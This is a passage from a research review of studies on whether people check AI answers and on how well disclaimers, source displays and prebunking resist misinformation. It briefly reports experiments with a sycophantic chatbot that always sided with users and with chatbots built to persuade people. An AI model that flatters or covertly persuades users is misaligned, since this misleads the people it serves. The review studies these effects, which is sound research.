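The experiment also varied the chatbot's tone. The warm version opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and closed with an offer to explore the topic further, but its content was otherwise the same. Warmth doubled the odds that a volunteer would adopt a wrong answer, raising the probability for a typical person from about 35% to 53%. Only seven people mentioned tone when asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot.

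Yazan and colleagues emphasize that a warm style made people more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong, because the effect on right answers just missed statistical significance. But the two effects are nearly the same size. Warmth raised the odds of agreeing by a factor of 2.1 for wrong answers and 1.9 for right ones. The simpler reading is that warmth makes people agree more whether the answer is right or wrong, which does harm only when the chatbot is wrong.

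The most surprising result is that opening other AI sources, such as a second chatbot or Google's AI summary, predicted accuracy, while opening ordinary web pages did not. Yazan and colleagues suggest that readers could check one AI answer with another. The correlation is weak support for that advice. They split it into differences between people and differences within one person's six answers. People who generally opened more AI sources were more accurate, but nobody was measurably more accurate on the particular questions for which they opened more. So the second chatbot may not have helped at all, and the people who habitually consult several tools may simply be better at this kind of question. (The opposite error is also possible, if people looked further on the questions they found hardest and this hid a real benefit.)

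The table adds another reason for caution, because other AI sources clearly helped only when the first chatbot was right, which means they mostly confirmed good answers. The comparison also put web search at a disadvantage, because the wrong options came from misleading search results. And the extension recorded that a page was open but not what was on it, so nobody knows how often the second AI gave the right answer. An experiment that randomly assigned people to a second chatbot or a search engine would directly test which one helps more.

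All of these people had agreed to install software that tracked their browsing, and most of those who started the survey quit at that step. The screen also had a search button right under the chatbot. People check answers much less outside the laboratory, where nobody is waiting for them to do it.

### Clicks in everyday searches

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analyzed March 2025 browsing records shared by 900 US adults. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary. When a page had a summary, they clicked a link in it in 1% of visits and an ordinary search result in 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

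The 1% is slightly too low, since Pew looked only at the first three links in each summary. The gap between 8% and 15% is harder to interpret because Google shows summaries mostly for questions and long searches, and someone who asks a short factual question may not need another page anyway.

A field experiment avoids that problem. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), a browser extension hid AI Overviews from 374 people for two weeks in January and February 2026, while 396 others saw Google as usual. On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks to outside sites per search, compared with 0.61 for people who had it hidden. 72% of these searches ended without any such click when the overview was shown, compared with 54% when it was hidden. The two groups hardly differed on searches that triggered no overview, so the overviews very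 probably caused the difference.

Hiding AI overviews increased clicks, almost entirely in searches where the overview would have appeared at the very top of the page. In those searches, clicks rose from 0.32 to 0.60 per search. People whose overviews were hidden were just as satisfied with their searches as people who still saw them, and over 95% of both groups either noticed no change or weren't sure.

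Clicks are an imperfect measure of checking. Most people who open a search result want to find something out rather than test a claim they have just read, and a few people check an answer hours later on another device. But readers who never open a source can't stumble on clues like the ones on Germain's hot-dog page, so by reducing clicks, Overviews remove many of these accidental checks.

People say they follow links more often than Pew found. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports an Ipsos poll of a representative UK sample for the AOP, a trade body for online publishers. In the poll, 34% said they would click at least one media link in a Google search with an AI Overview, 37% in Google's AI Mode and 26% in ChatGPT. The country, year and wording all differ from Pew's, but those differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap between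 34% and 1%, so people probably overstate how often they follow links.

The survey also suggests that people who use AI answers more check them less. About a quarter of monthly AI Mode users ended their search there, compared with almost 40% of daily users. Reeves thinks habit makes people complacent. Alternatively, people who are easily satisfied with AI answers may use them more, and a single survey can't separate the two explanations. If Reeves is right, the share of readers who check (v in the formula for the share misled) will fall as AI answers become routine.

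### Why a check can miss the error

Professional researchers should be good at checking AI answers, so Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 of them use AI tools for their own work. To avoid prompting the participants to check, the team didn't tell them beforehand that the study was about verification. Six postponed checking until they needed the information for a paper or thesis. Six noticed inaccuracies and accepted them anyway, sometimes because the error didn't matter for the task. One checked a quotation, found it genuine, and then accepted the next two without checking them.

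Those who did check often had trouble. Some references did not exist, and some links led to a dead or unrelated page. Some papers had relevant-sounding titles but did not support the claim. Readers who searched a paper for the model's wording could not find it if the model had paraphrased. One researcher discarded a possibly useful paper because the tool had wrongly labeled it a systematic review (a survey of existing studies), which the researcher did not want. The researcher had opened the page but did not discover the error.

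A sample of sixteen people can show how checks fail but not how often. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) measured how often cited pages fail to support the overviews' claims. They ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, collected 7,583 overviews, and split these into 98,020 single claims. A language model compared each claim with the full text of the cited pages and found that 11% lacked support. Of all the claims, 7.0% appeared in no cited page, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and 1.4% concerned points on which the cited pages disagreed. One overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but the cited page explained that the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit.

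The true figure is probably lower than 11%, because the study's software could not read social media pages and often fetched weather forecasts after they had changed. If social media posts supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cite them, the figure would drop to about 5.3%. The language model's verdicts seem reliable, since human reviewers agreed with 98 of the 100 they examined.

Even so, 58% of the overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. A typical overview makes 12 claims and cites eight pages, and few people will read all eight to look for one unsupported claim when the search itself took ten seconds.

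Checking whether a cited source supports a claim doesn't establish whether the claim is true. An overview that described bixonimania and linked to the preprint would have passed this test. Xu and colleagues also found that the quality of the cited sites was almost unrelated to whether the claims matched them, so restricting a system to reputable sites is unlikely to eliminate unsupported claims. Readers who skip the overview and scroll down don't clearly do better either. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, the cited sites averaged 0.73 and the ordinary first-page results 0.65.

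*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that a third of the individual claims in Google's AI Overviews lacked support, three times the share that Xu and colleagues found. Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, including ones that detect unsupported claims, did the analysis for the New York Times. The results differ partly because Oumi checked each claim only against the passages that Google's links pointed to, while Xu and colleagues used the whole page. Oumi tested 1,609 overviews with SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions from OpenAI. Of the overviews, 91% contained the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported by their sources. Google objects that SimpleQA does not resemble real searches and contains errors.

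Oumi also compared overviews from before and after Google switched from its Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3. The share that gave a right answer with at least one unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%, while the share with a wrong answer fell from 11% to 6%. The comparison covers only 158 questions, but if it holds up, the newer model makes fewer errors but also makes them harder for readers to find.

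In the Oumi data, a reader who believed only fully supported overviews would keep 630 right answers and reject 842 others to avoid at most 137 wrong ones. That is about six right answers lost for each wrong one avoided. A sensible reader would check only the sentence that answers the question, and would lose far fewer. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* makes the fair point that the overviews should be compared with what people would have learned without them, which neither audit did.

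Many readers judge an AI answer by the names of the sources it cites, without opening the pages. *AI Versus Accuracy?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) describes interviews by Nick Hagar and colleagues at Northwestern University with 20 people who use AI to follow the news. Participants scanned the citations for names like CNN or the New York Times and often took the name as proof without clicking. Some called this "a transitive property," meaning that because they trust CNN, they trust an answer that cites it. Twenty interviews are weak evidence about the public, but the Ipsos survey had a similar result. About a third of people saw no need to click when they completely trusted the source, the same share as when they completely distrusted it.

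Results from Xu and colleagues suggest that good sources don't guarantee accurate claims, so the shortcut can fail. A well-known source cited under an answer may therefore stop people from checking the answer without making it more reliable.

Searching independently can also mislead people. In 2024, before Google launched AI Overviews, Kevin Aslett and colleagues published five experiments in which people judged whether news articles were true. As Yazan and colleagues recount, searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true. People with low digital literacy were especially likely to come across unreliable results. Searches would have this effect in a data void, where few reliable pages cover a topic. Advice to "look it up" is therefore safest for claims that many reliable pages cover, which chatbots are also least likely to get wrong.

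### Making sources easier to see

If few people open sources, the operator can at least make them more visible. He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, tested this with 372 people who used a chatbot with web search to write a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the US should provide universal health care. Everyone got the same kind of answers, with numbered citations. Only the display of the sources differed:

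- a collapsed list that opened at a click
- a card that appeared when the cursor rested on a citation
- a full list under each answer
- a sidebar that kept each source next to the sentence citing it

The layout changed how people looked at sources. With the collapsed list, people opened a source 4.5 times on average and spent 69 seconds reading. With the pop-up cards, they opened one 1.2 times and spent 23 seconds. A card shows the title, the site and a short extract, which was apparently enough for most people. Like AI summaries, convenient previews may satisfy readers who would otherwise have opened the page. People with the sidebar looked at the most previews, hovering over source cards 33 times on average, and tended to go back to the sources while writing.

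He and Liu then had a language model grade the essays for critical thinking. Essays written with the sidebar got lower grades than those written with the collapsed list when the chatbot had cited few sources, and higher grades when it had cited many. Based on the published coefficients, essays from the two designs would get equal grades at roughly 20 citations per session. The average session had about 26, so the sidebar would have slightly raised the typical user's grade. Trust in the chatbot was about the same in all four groups. He and Liu take this to mean that designers can add some friction without driving people away, though sidebar users found it less useful when there were few sources.

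The sidebar is a system feature that supports individual vigilance, and unlike a site blocklist or a habit of distrust, it doesn't keep true information from the reader. But it is unproven whether it helps readers notice false claims. The instructions required everyone to cite at least four sources, so the test is weak evidence about people who would not otherwise look at any. The number of citations also depended partly on what people asked, and those who asked for more evidence may have been better writers to begin with. Most importantly, He and Liu planted no false claims in the chatbot's answers, and a good grade for an essay on health care does not mean that its writer would have noticed one.

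## Disclaimers and warnings about AI-written falsehoods

Chatbot companies usually print a warning near the chat box, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The warning takes almost no effort to add and doesn't withhold any true information from users. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested it against stronger measures in two experiments with 1,223 US adults.

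### Less trust, same influence

In the first experiment, 603 people read an article and then answered questions. Most of them got a 529-word piece, written by ChatGPT and lightly edited, in favor of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. Spearing and colleagues chose the subject because a pilot test showed that people tend to know the idea without knowing the details or holding a firm view. One group saw the byline "Alex Kennedy" and four groups saw "ChatGPT". Three of the ChatGPT groups also got a message:

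- a trust boost before the article, which praised the data and safeguards behind AI systems
- an inoculation before the article, which explained that AI systems absorb human biases and sometimes produce outright falsehoods
- the ChatGPT disclaimer quoted above, placed after the article

A control group read about a radio host's retirement instead. Everyone then rated seven statements about trickle-down economics and eight about trust in AI-generated content, on scales from 0 to 10.

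The article moved readers toward its position, and a human byline made no significant difference. The inoculation lowered general trust in AI-generated information by about 0.4 standard deviations, a moderate effect, but inoculated readers agreed with the article almost as much as readers who got no message. The disclaimer and the trust boost had no significant effect on trust or agreement.

The second experiment, with 620 people, used a more misleading article. ChatGPT wrote 20 misleading statements with fake experts, statistics and quotations, and the team kept the seven that a pilot sample found most persuasive. In one, a nonexistent Professor Michael Roberts is credited with showing that tax incentives raised innovation and patent filings by 30%. The new inoculation message warned about this tactic. Another group got a 77-word debunking after the article. It said that fact-checkers had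 found some of the arguments misleading, and it summarized the main criticisms of the theory. A third group got both messages.

The table shows how much more each group still agreed with trickle-down economics than the control group did. The gaps are calculated from the published test statistics, assuming groups of equal size.

| Message with the ChatGPT article | Gap to control group (standard deviations) | Share of the article's influence removed |
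|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | – |
| Inoculation before | 0.60 | 30% |
| Debunking after | 0.48 | 43% |
| Both | 0.20 | 76% |

The debunking had a significant effect (0.36 standard deviations), but the inoculation did not (0.25). Only the group that received both messages was statistically indistinguishable from the control group, so Spearing and colleagues conclude that the combination eliminated the article's influence. The table suggests that about a quarter of that influence may have survived. With about 100 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 or larger, so it could easily have missed a remaining gap of 0.2.

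The same applies to the inoculation. Its effect did not differ significantly from the debunking's, and the two effects add up to nearly the effect of using both, so the simplest reading is that the inoculation worked a little. It removed less in the first experiment (about 0.07), where the text was vaguer about what AI gets wrong, but chance could explain that difference.

Two features of the design make the debunking result harder to interpret. The questions measured agreement with an economic policy that people can support for other reasons, and nobody was asked whether Professor Roberts exists. The debunking also contained arguments against the policy, which might have lowered agreement even among people who had never read the article. Spearing and colleagues also point out that no group read an accurate AI-written article. The experiments therefore can't show how much true information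 a distrustful reader would have rejected.

### Why distrust can leave a claim intact

To reject the claim about patents, even a reader who distrusts ChatGPT needs some reason to think that this particular claim is false. The warning doesn't provide one, and few people know enough about tax incentives to come up with one themselves. The claim is plausible and may be the only thing they have ever read on the subject, so it still shapes their answer when someone asks about tax cuts.

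In a related problem, which psychologists call the continued influence effect, people keep using a false claim in their reasoning even after a clear correction. Corrections work better when they explain why the claim was wrong, because people then have something to replace it with. A debunking gives at least some of that explanation, but a warning about the source can't, because it comes before the claim.

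Discrediting a source can work, however. In experiments on fictional events, *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (Ecker, Prike et al., 2024) found that people relied less on a false claim when they learned right afterwards that its source had a conflict of interest or a poor record. Spearing and colleagues suggest that background knowledge explains the difference. A warning can prompt someone who hears a dubious story about why a restaurant closed to think of other reasons, but someone who knows nothing about the subject can't use the warning, and an expert doesn't need it. Another possible explanation is overconfidence, since people tend to think they would notice a falsehood and that warnings are for others.

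Debunking requires somebody to know that the claim is false and then reach the people who read it. A newspaper can print a correction where its readers will see it, but an AI answer is shown once, to one person, in wording that nobody else may ever see. Correcting the record on the web may not help that person and, as in the hot-dog case, may backfire. A chatbot company that stores conversations could write to everyone who had asked about bixonimania, much as a carmaker contacts the owners of a faulty model. That would be debunking after exposure in the form that worked in the experiment.

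### When a general warning helps

The standard ChatGPT warning made little difference in one study of medical students, who seem a promising audience for a warning because they know enough to argue with a chatbot. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 students three deliberately ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After a student chose one, feedback attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other. Half the students saw the warning with this feedback. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% of the time without it.

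The students already had little trust in the AI. They gave its advice about half the weight that people gave to advice in earlier research, and Kıyak and colleagues suspect that extra caution makes no difference below a certain level of trust. The estimate is also imprecise, since the data are compatible with anything from a halving to a doubling of the odds of switching. Because both diagnoses fitted each case, the experiment could not show whether a warning helps anyone catch an error. Students who kept their diagnosis explained their disagreement somewhat more often when warned (60% against 51%), but the difference just missed statistical significance.

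Two other experiments had better results. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people 18 chatbot answers, of which six were true, six contained a subtle fabrication and six a blatant one. Half the participants saw a general warning that the answers might be inaccurate. The warning raised recognition of subtle fabrications from 25% to 32%, and of blatant ones from 48% to 57%. It did not change ratings of the true answers, so it helped people tell true answers from false ones without adding general distrust. However, warned participants still missed 68% of the subtle fabrications, and they were just as willing to share false answers as unwarned ones.

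Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test, then showed them a chatbot's advice and let them answer again. Half the advice was wrong. When the chatbot disagreed with them, people who saw no disclaimer switched to its answer 66% of the time if it was right and 56% of the time if it was wrong. For people who saw a reminder to verify with each piece of advice, the figures were 71% and 44%, a gap of 27 points instead of 10. But the reminder did not help people estimating the number of beans in a jar, and the improvement on the logic questions was barely statistically significant in a study that made many comparisons.

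The participants these warnings helped were already judging the answers. Nahar and colleagues asked participants to rate each answer's accuracy, while Bo and colleagues had them think through the question beforehand and paid a bonus for correct answers. Participants could also often find the error by reasoning, at least in the logic questions. People with a task to finish are probably less alert. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that warnings and labels alone are unlikely to make users skeptical or lead them to rely on AI the right amount. They think it matters more whether the system shows which content is risky and makes checking feasible.

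### Warnings in live conversations

The participants in all these studies read fixed texts. Several experiments from 2026 tested warnings in real conversations, though mostly to counter flattery or persuasion. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that always took their side, while a banner stayed on the screen. A banner stating only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. Other banners added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong. People who saw these trusted the chatbot slightly less and found it less objective, but they were about as sure as everyone else that they had been in the right, and no more willing to make amends.

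Ibrahim and colleagues warn that such labels may offer "a false sense of protection", but their data are a little less clear. The explicit banners lowered ratings of trust and objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and people's belief that they were right by 0.08 or 0.09. The team had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would matter, and the margins of error on the belief results extend to 0.19 and 0.20. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether the banners had a worthwhile effect on that belief, though any effect was probably small.

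Warnings against persuasion look more effective. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people who learned before a chat that the chatbot would try to persuade them were persuaded less. A plain AI label could add little, because 98% of people who saw no label knew they were talking to a chatbot. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also reports that a warning before a conversation helped protect people when a language model tried to change their views. In one of its studies, some participants also learned the model's specific motives.

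These results may not carry over to factual errors. Someone who knows that a chatbot is trying to promote a policy can discount what it writes in favor of that policy. A chatbot that repeats a false claim from a web page has no motive to disclose, and the claim appears among true ones. Sperber and colleagues distinguish a source's competence from its good will. A disclosure of intent concerns good will, so the reader can infer in which direction the chatbot is likely to mislead. The warning that a chatbot "can make mistakes" concerns competence and doesn't indicate a direction.

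*Safety Nudges* (2026) comes closest to a test of warnings in deployed chatbots. It describes a browser extension that displays warnings inside ChatGPT and Claude as people use them. The researchers treat the changes in people's behavior as descriptive only, because participants' tasks may have changed from week to week and participants may have become more aware that someone was studying the risks. They also call for longer trials to find out whether people keep paying attention once the tool is no longer new.

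### Naming where a system fails

A more specific warning tells people which answers to doubt. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this with 225 people who judged whether hotel reviews were fake, or classified bird photos or satellite images. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some also saw descriptions of its weaknesses, such as confusing two kinds of bird 80% of the time. The AI was a mock-up that got 95% of ordinary items right, but only 40% and 20% of those in two small groups of difficult items.

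The notes worked best on two similar species of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse than people with no AI, because they followed its mistakes. With the note, people caught the errors and did about as well as those working alone. This improvement in error detection makes targeted warnings look promising.

The notes did not help with the difficult hotel reviews. For one type, the AI was right 20% of the time, so anyone who chose the opposite of its answer would have been right 80% of the time, yet people with the note did no better than people without it. Knowing that the AI was probably wrong was apparently not enough for people who could not judge the review themselves. Spearing's readers had a similar problem with trickle-down economics.

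Blanchard and colleagues' notes significantly raised overall accuracy in two of the three tasks, and only in comparison with people who had no AI, although the paper claims improvements in all three. Much of the gain came from ordinary items, where people made good use of an AI that was usually right. The notes did not change how much people said they trusted the AI, although some people used its answers better. Spearing and colleagues, by contrast, found lower trust but little change in what people believed.

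An automatic version of such notes could mark the doubtful parts of each answer, but readers don't necessarily use the marks as intended. In the logic test, Bo and colleagues highlighted the words about which the model was least certain. People then followed wrong advice less often (38% instead of 56%), but they also followed right advice less often (52% instead of 66%), so most of the change looks like general distrust. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested labels, percentages and source notes on chatbot answers with 5,151 people. The indicators had small effects on how accurate people thought an answer was, and these effects vanished once people learned whether it was correct. People were skeptical of medical answers whichever indicator they carried.

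In interviews with eight users, Warren and colleagues found that some read a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate or as how faithful the answer was to the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so the user didn't need to. Confidence labels are supposed to guide users' checking, but they can therefore discourage it.

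For AI answers that draw on the web, a plainer note might work better, such as "everything here comes from one person's website". It would have given readers of the hot-dog claim a specific reason for doubt, even if they knew nothing about the subject. None of these experiments tested such a note, and, like a two-source rule, it would have worked less well for bixonimania.

### Reasons to keep a disclaimer

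The best argument for disclaimers is that they are cheap and seem to do little harm. Nahar and colleagues found no loss of belief in true answers, and Bo and colleagues found no significant drop in the use of good advice. If the laboratory results hold in everyday use, a company that answers millions of questions a day could prevent many false beliefs with an improvement of a few percentage points. New users probably have the most to learn from a disclaimer, since they may not know that a fluent answer can be false.

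The effect may also fade. Every participant saw the warning for minutes, whereas a regular user sees it every day for years. Bo and colleagues expect users to become numb to it, as hospital staff do to frequent false alarms, and suggest showing it only when errors are especially likely. Users could then infer from its presence or absence whether an error was more or less likely.

A company's advertising can also undermine its disclaimer. Blanchard and colleagues point out that people who hear that a tool is reliable have less reason to check it. In one US case, DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 after advertising its chatbot, without evidence, as equivalent to a human lawyer. The Air Canada ruling suggests that a disclaimer doesn't reliably protect a company in court either. The greater risk is that a disclaimer takes the place of changes that would reduce the number of false answers, a concern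 Chater and Loewenstein have about i-frame measures generally.

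## Prebunking campaigns on social media and before an election

Prebunking gives readers an example of a false claim in advance, together with its refutation, while a label saying that chatbots can make mistakes gives no example. Some prebunks refute a particular claim that people are likely to encounter, such as a rumor about dead voters. Others explain a technique that many false claims share, such as frightening the reader. A campaign on Instagram tested a prebunk about a technique, and an experiment with US voters tested prebunks of particular rumors.

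### A 19-second video on Instagram

In February 2025, Instagram users in the UK began to see a 19-second video among the stories in their feed. It warned that posts can play on their emotions and gave the invented headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer" as an example. The campaign, which van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) describe in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, reached 375,597 people aged 18 to 34.

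Instagram's advertising software can't assign users to groups at random, so the researchers split them by month of birth. People born in April, July or October formed the control group and did not get the video. Between one and ten days later, users in both groups saw a poll among their stories that showed an invented headline and asked which manipulation technique the headline used. The two possible answers were fearmongering, which was correct, and false dilemma. The researchers collected 403 responses from each group. Of the people who had watched the video, 59.6% answered correctly, against 38.2% of the control group. The gap was 21 percentage points, with a margin of error from 15 to 28. When the researchers repeated the poll five months later, the gap was 22 points.

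That is a remarkable effect for 19 seconds of attention. At the reported $8.25 per thousand showings, the campaign would have cost about $7,300.

But the two groups were not really comparable. The poll went only to people who had watched at least half of the video, about 12% of those it reached, while the control group had no such filter. People who stop to watch a video about manipulation may already know more about it than people who scroll past, and splitting users by birth month doesn't correct for that difference. Even if the 21 points held for everyone who watched half the video, the campaign would have taught about 9,700 people to name the technique, or 2.6% of those it reached, at about 75 cents per person taught. Fewer than 1% of the viewers answered the poll, so the figure could be much too high or too low.

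The question also measured only whether people could name a technique, which is narrower than resistance to falsehoods. The control group scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so many people probably misunderstood the terms. Someone who has recently watched a video about frightening headlines has a good reason to pick the answer with "fear" in it, even if they wouldn't notice the technique in a real post. The poll did not ask whether people believed the headline. It also included no honest headline, so it can't show whether the video made people more suspicious of honest news. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that naming a technique is only a first step, and that Instagram allows just one question with two answers.

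They also recount an earlier YouTube campaign, which did assign viewers at random and improved recognition of manipulation techniques by about 5 to 10% within a day of the video. This result is probably a better guide to what a short video can do. Google's Jigsaw unit funded the Instagram study, and Google has shown prebunking videos to hundreds of millions of people.

### Rumors before the 2024 election

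In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that asked people what they believed. They surveyed 5,432 registered US voters in the twelve days before the November 2024 presidential election, and 4,385 of them answered again between November 11 and 15, after the result was known.

A random draw gave each voter one of two topics, either the claim that noncitizens had voted in Arizona and Nevada in numbers that could change results or the claim that voter rolls were full of dead people and 150-year-olds. A second draw decided whether the voter got a prebunk on that topic or a text on a more neutral subject, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two short, real articles that made the false claims and rated their agreement with them from 0 to 10.

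OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the prebunks. In earlier work, the team had used researchers' reviews of the model's drafts to refine its instructions, and had found no sign that its texts worked less well than human ones. About a tenth of the voters read the prebunk as an article, and the rest discussed it with a chatbot. The chatbot followed a script in which it raised each rumor, set out the evidence against it and asked for the voter's reaction. One component interpreted the voter's messages, a second tracked progress through the script, and a third wrote the replies from the article and from facts published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

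Before the experiment, average agreement with the rumors was 4.7, about 2.5 among Democrats and about 7 among Republicans. The prebunks lowered agreement by 0.32 points compared with the neutral texts. After the misleading articles, voters who had read a neutral text believed the rumors 0.19 points more, while those who had read a prebunk believed them 0.13 points less. The prebunks more than offset the articles and worked about equally well for both parties. The effect is small next to the gap of more than four points between the parties. But the estimate includes everyone who was offered a prebunk, even people who closed the article within five seconds, whereas the Instagram figure includes only people who watched.

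At the follow-up, the prebunked voters' agreement was still 0.20 points lower. Their confidence that votes across the country would be counted accurately rose by 0.16 points at first, but after the election the difference was only 0.08 points, which could be due to chance. By then Republicans, whose candidate had won, had become much more confident whether or not they had seen a prebunk, and this shift was several times larger than the prebunk's effect.

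People who had read a prebunk about voter rolls also became more doubtful about noncitizen voting, and vice versa. This effect on the unassigned topic was larger than the intended one, at 0.48 points immediately and 0.44 at the follow-up, possibly because voters had not just read two articles arguing for that topic's rumors. Linegar and colleagues see the effect as a sign of broader resistance to election rumors. But voters may instead have become more doubtful of any claim that something is wrong with elections, including true ones. The experiment can't rule this out because its main outcomes included no true report, such as a county admitting that it had counted some ballots twice. The rise in confidence in the national count fits both explanations.

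The team had predicted that the chatbot would work better than the article, but reported that the two did comparably well against the rumors. Only 624 people were assigned to the article, compared with 4,808 to the chatbot, so the experiment could have detected only a large difference. The article is the sensible choice for an election office with little money until someone shows that the chatbot works better by enough to justify its cost.

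*Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation* (Szabó, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller experiment in which the chatbot had a more active role. It recruited 65 people and analyzed the answers of 61. Each person took four lessons, on binge drinking, dental hygiene, protecting nature, and exercise and mental health. In one lesson, a chatbot called Forty first appeared to hold the false view and then led the person to refute it. In the other three, the person read an essay supporting the true view, wrote rebuttals of common misconceptions, or did nothing. Each lesson ended with a persuasive, misleading essay.

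On a 15-point scale, people's certainty about the true claim fell by 2.2 points after the misleading essay if they had done nothing beforehand, and by 0.5 points if they had talked to the chatbot. It fell by 1.8 points among those who had read an essay beforehand and by 1.6 among those who had written one. But the chatbot's advantage depends on the analysis. In a model that allowed for differences between people and between topics, the chatbot was only 0.3 points better than doing nothing, and none of the methods had a significant effect. If certainty is measured from the start of the lesson instead, the people who read an essay lost the least. Everyone saw the misleading essay immediately after the lesson, so the experiment did not test how long the protection lasts.

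### How fast the protection fades

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) followed the effects of prebunks for about a month in five experiments with 11,759 people. The prebunks were a text about climate science, a short video about emotional language, and *Bad News*, an online game in which players spread false news and learn six techniques for doing so. Some people got a booster, a second prebunk eight or nine days after the first. The table gives the difference from the control group in standard deviations. The video figures come from the last of three video experiments, which had no measurement at the times marked with a dash.

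| Prebunk | Same day | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25–0.44 |

The text lost about half its effect in eight days and much less over the next three weeks, which is roughly how people forget other things. The game's effect faded fastest. The video began with the smallest effect but kept most of it, although Maertens and colleagues are inconsistent about this. They write in their abstract that videos can work for a month, but in their discussion that the effect lost significance within two weeks without a booster.

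People's memory of the prebunk was a far better predictor of how well they later resisted false claims than their motivation to resist. The results for the video boosters were consistent with this. After 29 days, the effect was 0.26 with a booster that reminded people of the threat from misinformation without explaining the technique again, 0.25 with one that repeated the original video, and 0.44 with one that explained again how to spot emotional manipulation but left out the threat. Without a booster, it was 0.23, so only the third booster clearly helped. The booster for the text, a second reading of the same message, also seemed to help, but the difference between one reading and two could be chance. The booster for the game improved people's memory of it but did not restore a significant effect.

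These results make the Instagram follow-up look odd. In the laboratory the video lost about a fifth of its effect in a month, while on Instagram the gap was as wide after five months as after a few days. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that a short message about a single technique is easier to remember, and that the more motivated users may have answered the second poll. It is also possible that the people who chose to watch the video were already better at the question, in which case part of the gap would have existed before the campaign and would not fade.

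Boosters are also harder to deliver outside an experiment because nobody pays people to come back. An advertiser can show a second video to people who watched the first, but on Instagram, seven out of eight people scrolled on before the first video was half over.

### Better judgment or more distrust

Researchers disagree about whether prebunking helps people tell true claims from false ones or only makes them more distrustful in general. Neither the Instagram campaign nor the election experiment can settle this, because neither reports how prebunking changed people's belief in true claims.

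The dispute began with the game *Bad News*, which more than a million people have played. Its designers had mostly reported that players rated false headlines as less reliable after the game. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalyzed the data with signal detection theory, this time including the ratings of true headlines. In all but two cases, players had become more distrustful in general but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reported similar results from independent replications, in which players' belief in false and true tweets fell by about the same amount.

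Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham then examined the two exceptions in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*. In one, the researchers had written the false headlines themselves, while the true ones had been widely reported. Players gave the true headlines nearly the highest possible rating before the game, which left little room for a change to show. The other study, of 1,002 people in India, found a sizable improvement of 0.45 standard deviations. But everyone judged the two sets of headlines in the same order, one before the game and one after, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for about half of them. Discrimination did not improve significantly, and distrust did not increase.

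Proponents respond with the meta-analysis by Simchon and colleagues described in the first section, which found better discrimination without added distrust. The psychologist Tom Stafford calls the result "a clear signal, if not decisive" in his newsletter article *Helping people spot misinformation*. He is cautious because all 33 experiments come from the same extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as false headlines that are unrealistically easy to recognize, pooling them doesn't remove it. Sander van der Linden is an author of the meta-analysis and of the Instagram, election and booster studies.

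Another meta-analysis, the preprint *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, found evidence against prebunking in 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. Inoculation and media literacy training did not improve discrimination, the ability to tell true information from false, and they made people more likely to call any information false. Paying people for correct answers improved discrimination without adding distrust, which suggests that many people can already tell true news from false when they have a reason to try. However, some improvement in discrimination appeared three to four weeks after the intervention, together with more distrust, whereas Maertens and colleagues found that effects shrink over that time.

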